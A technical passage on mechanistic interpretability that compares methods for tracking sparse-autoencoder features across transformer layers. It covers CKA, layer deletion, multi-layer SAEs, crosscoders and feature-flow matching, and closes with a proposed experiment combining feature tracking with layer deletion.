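The two models have the same number of new features at every layer and the same average feature lifetime. Distinguishing them requires comparing more distant layers or measuring how long individual features last.

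CKA has a further limitation, because it ignores any rotation of the whole stream. Suppose the stream has two numbers and holds two features, A and B. One layer turns everything by 90 degrees:

| Text contains | Stream before the layer | Stream after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| A and B | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The dot product of any two texts' activations is the same before and after, so CKA is exactly 1, even though both features have changed direction completely. A and B would end at this layer under a direction test but persist under an activity test. A later layer that reads A from the first number would get 0 from a text with A and −1 from a text with B.

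### What deletion rules out

Deletion experiments limit how abruptly a model could be changing its encoding. If a middle layer moved every feature to a new direction, deleting it would leave later layers with features in the old directions, and predictions should collapse. Predictions don't collapse when a middle layer is deleted. The first layer may be an exception. Lad and colleagues describe it as moving from the embedding's basis to the residual stream's basis, and deleting it makes predictions collapse, although that collapse has other possible causes.

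A layer that re-encodes a minority of features is much harder to rule out. Suppose the stream is a sum of many equally strong features at right angles to one another, and a layer moves a share $q$ of them to unused directions. For each of these features it has to cancel the old component and write a new one. Relative to the stream, the length of its update is

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \sqrt{2q}$$

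and the cosine similarity between the stream before and after is $1-q$.

| Share of features moved | Relative length of update | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.41 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Deleting the layer in the last row would disturb only one feature in twenty. Tao and colleagues measured an average update in OLMo-2 7B of about 0.39 times the size of the stream. On the assumptions above, an update of that size would move about 8% of the features. If each layer moved a random 8%, only 7% of the starting features would still be in their original direction after 32 layers.

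An update of the same size could instead turn every feature by about 22 degrees. A layer that missed one turn would still receive each feature at about 92% of its normal strength, so deletion might do little harm. But four turns in the same direction would add up to a right angle. Mild damage from deleting a layer is therefore evidence against a sudden change of encoding at one layer, but not against slow drift.

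### Suppression is not erasure

The claim that the last layers eliminate obsolete features rests partly on suppression neurons, but these neurons can lower a token's logit without removing the feature that raised it. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream raise the logit of "1970" equally, and a feature for dates has set the first to 2. A suppression neuron that writes −2 into the second brings the logit back to zero and leaves the feature unchanged.

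Csordás and colleagues use the average cosine similarity between a layer's update and the stream as a sign of erasing or strengthening, but this measure can miss erasure or suggest it where there was none. If the stream is (3, 1) and a layer adds (1, −1), the result is (4, 0). The layer has completely erased whatever the second number stood for, but the cosine is +0.45 because the layer also strengthened the first. The opposite error arises because models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. If the stream holds feature A along (1, 0) and a layer writes a new feature B along (−0.2, 0.98), the cosine is −0.2 even though the layer only added B. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation may not fully apply to features that overlap in this way.

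### One dictionary for every layer

Measuring how long features last directly requires tracking individual features across layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from all layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every layer, so researchers can see which layers it is active in. Most of the models were Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The team expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

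For feature $j$ at token $t$, they turned the activations $z_j(t,\ell)$ into a distribution over layers:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(t,\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(t,\ell')}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, and grows as its activity spreads across layers. Over 10 million tokens, features were active at many different layers, and the variance for one feature was 54–88% of the variance for all features. On a single token, however, a feature's variance was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens. For example, a feature might be active around layer 6 on one token and around layer 14 on another. This fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that the depth at which a prediction becomes readable varies greatly between tokens.

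Lawson and colleagues conclude that most activations on a given prompt are isolated to a single layer. The variance ratio alone is also consistent with longer runs. A run of $m$ neighbouring layers with equal activation has a variance of $(m^2-1)/12$. If a feature's activity over all tokens is spread evenly across 24 layers, its variance is 47.9, so a ratio of 1% corresponds to a run of about three layers and a ratio of 10% to nearly eight. The average ratio could also come from many single-layer activations and a few long ones, which is closer to the plots for an example prompt.

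The method could shorten the runs artificially in two ways. The SAE kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature that slipped from 32nd to 33rd place counted as inactive. It also gave each feature a fixed direction, so a feature that drifts will eventually stop registering. To test for drift, Lawson and colleagues corrected each layer's stream with the tuned lens before encoding it. This made activations on single tokens somewhat more spread out, but the overall results were similar. The test is only partial, because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the next-token prediction and may leave features misaligned if they hardly affect that prediction.

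A fixed direction can also make features' lifetimes look too long. In the rotation example, the direction (0, 1) represents B before the layer and A after it, so a shared dictionary would record one feature active at both layers. Some of the spread of features over many layers could come from directions that change meaning.

The dictionary also misses something the models use. When the team replaced a layer's stream with the SAE's reconstruction, the Pythia models' loss rose by 0.40 to 0.57 on average. Nobody knows how long the missing part lasts.

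### Matching features by when they are active

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one per layer with 24,576 features each. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature in the next layer. They counted a feature as passed through if the correlation was at least 0.95. At each layer, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

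Some features did last, such as one for the word "panic" that continued from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 at each step. However, high correlations at each step don't guarantee that the first and last features are similar, because small differences can add up. If each correlation is treated as the cosine of an angle, a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees, and five such steps can add up to about 90 degrees, which means no correlation. For the "panic" feature, the step-by-step correlations guarantee a correlation of at least 0.64 between layers 0 and 5. Comparing those two layers directly would give the actual value.

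The number of features that appear to end depends largely on the correlation threshold. Balcells and colleagues chose 0.95 after an experimenter judged whether pairs of features had the same meaning, based on descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Those descriptions were often wrong. One feature was active on the words "pad" and "pads", but its description mentioned padding and cushioning. Its counterpart in the next layer, with a correlation of 0.99, was described as relating to objects with flat surfaces. Errors like this make equivalent features look different and could have led to a threshold that was too high.

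Separate SAEs may also divide the same information differently. If the dictionary at layer 5 has one feature for "evidence" and the dictionary at layer 6 has two, each covering half the cases, the layer 5 feature's correlation with either of them is only about 0.7. The method then counts one death and two births, even if the model's representation hasn't changed.

Balcells and colleagues also considered the possible error that a feature remains in the stream but the next SAE fails to capture it. They took features with no good match in the next layer and looked for their directions in the part of the stream that the next SAE couldn't reconstruct. They found no sign of them there and suggested that the features may have split or merged. This check used each feature's old direction, so it would also miss a feature whose direction had changed.

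They then tested whether correlated features are causally connected by switching off the earlier one and measuring the change in the later one. The effect tended to be larger when the correlation was stronger, but the relationship was loose. Switching off one feature at a time underestimates the connection when another feature can activate the same later one.

### Letting the direction change

A crosscoder is a dictionary that assigns each feature one activation for all layers and a separate vector for each layer. The length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present at that layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) report preliminary results from a crosscoder trained on an 18-layer model in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. The crosscoder reconstructed the streams much better than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features,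 so the layers must share a good deal of structure.

Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. Their strength sometimes dropped suddenly but often declined gradually, and many features remained substantial across most or all of the model. Their directions were far more stable than expected by chance, but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the feature stayed strong.

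A feature can drift this way without any layer cancelling its old direction. If a feature lies along (1, 0) and a later layer adds (0, 0.5) whenever the feature is present, its direction turns by about 27 degrees while the original component stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence for such additions. They trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, and found some features only in the stream, some only in the output, and some in both. For features in both, the direction in the stream and the direction in the output were only weakly related on average. MLPs therefore seem to relay many existing features along new directions.

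The gradual decline after the peak is also weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because the team normalized each layer's activations before training. A component of length 3 that no layer changes would appear to shrink by three-quarters as the stream's norm grew from 30 to 120. This dilution can't explain the rise before the peak, which requires new updates.

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token for all layers and lets its direction vary by layer, so it can't detect that a feature starts at layer 6 on one token and at layer 14 on another. Lawson and colleagues found this kind of variation between tokens, using a method that fixes the direction and lets activity vary by layer. The same model could therefore produce both the short runs in their study and the long-lasting features in the crosscoder study.

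### Tracing features to their source

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues worked backwards from each feature in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model. For a feature in the stream after a layer, they found the most similar direction in each of the dictionaries for the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output.

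| Similar to a feature in the earlier stream | Similar to a feature in a sublayer's output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | carried over unchanged |
| yes | yes | carried over and processed by the layer |
| no | yes | new at this layer |
| no | no | this method can't explain it |

This comparison uses only the dictionaries' weights. The researchers then checked it on web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code by recording which matched features were active on the same token.

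They also tested the matches causally at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the best-matching predecessor switched off the later feature much more often than removing a random one of the five closest matches. Removing a predecessor had less effect if another was active too, so a layer can maintain one feature from several sources. The test covered only features with an active predecessor, so it left out those the method couldn't explain.

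A search for the most similar direction always returns something, so how long a feature appears to last depends on how similar a match has to be. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity in single cells, found a matching direction in the neighbouring layer for only 2–3% of features. Of the features at layer 0, 98.2% were present in three layers or fewer and 1.8% in four to ten. If every feature had the same 2.5% chance of surviving each layer, only about one in 64,000 would reach a fourth. By this measure, the model therefore seems to have a mixture of very short-lived and fairly long-lived features, rather than features that are all equally likely to disappear at each layer.

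In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how often matching features by direction misses a connection between layers. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, they looked for cases in which a feature in the residual stream and a feature in the MLP output together predict a feature in the next layer's residual stream. They counted a case as confirmed if removing the MLP feature changed the resulting feature by at least two of its standard deviations. Of the 38,125 confirmed cases, 88.0% had no pair of directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and matching with a threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. The corresponding figures for Gemma 3 4B were 53.6% and 18.9%, but the team tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model.

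The study selected cases in which the MLP changes something, which largely excludes features that simply pass through the layer, and one feature can appear in many cases. The 88% therefore isn't the share of lasting features that direction matching overlooks. A change of two standard deviations, which meets the criterion, may also be small. For example, a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, always at a value of 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a loss of about 6% of its activation would be enough. The result does show that two features can be causally linked without having similar directions. A high cosine was a good sign of a link, since 70.2% of candidates passed the removal test where the MLP feature and the resulting feature had a cosine of at least 0.7.

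### How far the method decides the answer

Each way of following a feature has its own typical errors:

| Method | Can report an ending although the feature persists | Can report persistence although the feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary for all layers | if the feature drifts or becomes relatively weak | if another feature takes over its direction |
| Separate dictionaries matched by activity | if the next dictionary splits or merges it | if two different features always occur together |
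| Separate dictionaries matched by direction | if the feature drifts | if another feature takes over its direction |
| Crosscoder | if the feature becomes relatively weak | if it is present at different layers on different tokens |

Laptev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikita Balagansky and others in which most features stayed relatively unchanged from layer to layer. Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of features appeared or disappeared. The two studies used different models and different definitions of a match, and their results don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

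Measured turnover also depends on how features are counted. Balcells and colleagues counted each dictionary feature once, however rarely it was active. To study the origins of features in Gemma, Laptev and colleagues counted features that were active on randomly chosen tokens, which gives common features more weight. Suppose 80% of features are rare and have no match in the next layer, while the other 20% all persist and account for 80% of activations. Turnover would be 80% if each feature were counted once, but 20% if features were weighted by how often they are active.

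A basic control would be to train two SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points and match their features. Any failures to match must come from the dictionaries, because the layer is the same. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so the background rate of failed matches could be large. The rate at which features seem to end between two layers is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds this background rate.

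### Do births and deaths cluster at the boundaries?

If the lifetimes of features followed the four stages, features should appear and disappear most often at the boundaries between stages. Laptev and colleagues come closest to testing this. In Gemma 2 2B, the proportions of features with different origins changed after layers 5 and 15 (counting from 0), at about 23% and 62% of the model's depth. From layer 18, at about 73%, new features became rarer and more features came from the previous layer.

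Lad and colleagues place their main boundary around the middle of the model and find that prediction neurons peak about 85% of the way through. The drop in new features therefore falls well inside the prediction ensembling stage. However, the four-stage study didn't include Gemma 2 among its sixteen models, and neither study gives a margin of error for its boundaries.

Results for late layers also differ between studies. In Gemma, most features in the later layers came from the previous layer, while in GPT-2 Small most had no match in the previous layer. Only the GPT-2 Small result resembles what we would expect if late layers replaced existing features with something closer to a prediction.

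Lindsey and colleagues also trained crosscoders in which each feature could cover only a limited window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved fairly steadily, with no obvious levelling off. If most features lasted for the length of a stage, the improvement should have slowed once the window was that long. The result fits a broad range of feature lifetimes better than one typical lifetime.

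A proper test of whether feature births and deaths cluster at stage boundaries needs a baseline. A 32-layer model has 31 transitions between neighbouring layers. Three stage boundaries, each with a margin of one transition on either side, cover nine of them. If births and deaths were spread evenly, 29% would fall near a boundary. None of these studies compares its counts with such a baseline.

### Tracking features through a deletion

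Tracking studies follow features in an intact model, and deletion studies measure only what happens to the output. Combining the two would show what a layer does to the features that pass through it. GPT-2 Small is a practical starting point because it belongs to the original sixteen models and already has an SAE for every layer. A 32-layer model such as Pythia 2.8B would be better for locating boundaries. The experiment could go as follows:

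1. Fix the stage boundaries and their margins in advance, using measurements that don't involve SAEs.
2. Track features in the intact model with two methods, one that fixes the direction and one that matches activity. Measure the background rate of failed matches with a second SAE at each layer.
3. Record each feature's start and end on each token, not only on average. Compare layers one, five and ten apart, so that random turnover and a permanent core give different results.
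4. Delete one layer, run the same tokens again and encode every later stream. Repeat with mean ablation, because losing a constant could push features below an SAE's threshold.
5. Swap the layer with its neighbour on the same tokens.
6. As controls, add random vectors of the same length as the missing update, and use updates borrowed from other positions. The SAEs learned from intact streams, so some features will seem to vanish after any disturbance of that size.
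7. Remove individual features at successive layers of the intact model to find the last layer at which each one still affects the prediction.

For each feature, the comparison between the intact and altered runs has several possible outcomes:

| After deleting layer 10 | Likely role of layer 10 |
|---|---|
| The feature continues as before | it does nothing essential for this feature |
| The feature is missing at all later layers | it creates or maintains the feature |
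| The feature stays in its old direction, which it leaves in the intact model | it re-encodes the feature |
| The feature is missing at first but returns later | it creates the feature, and later layers can supply it too |
| The feature lasts longer than in the intact model | it normally cancels the feature |

When a feature returns after a deletion, comparing what later layers add in the intact and altered runs shows whether they rebuilt it in response to the loss. Suppose the feature has a strength of 2 after layer 12 in the altered run. If layer 12 adds 2 in both runs, it was already a second source of the feature. If it adds nothing in the intact model but 2 after the deletion, it rebuilt the feature. Studies of self-repair make the same distinction for logits, between existing opposition and dormant backups.

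Swapping layers 10 and 11 helps separate features that layer 10 makes by itself from those that layer 11 builds from layer 10's output. When layer 11 runs first, a feature that depends only on layer 10 should appear one step late. A feature that layer 11 derives from layer 10's update should be weak or missing unless a later layer can produce it. Many swaps may have only mild effects because the features arrive one layer late but still early enough for the layers that use them.

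The experiment would also test the claim that the last layers eliminate obsolete features. A layer that does this should write a vector that cancels a specific feature, shrinking it more than any general shortening of the stream would. Deleting the layer should leave that feature at its earlier strength, while removing the feature just before the layer should hardly affect the output. If late features instead keep their length and only make up a smaller share of the stream, the fourth stage changes the prediction without eliminating them.
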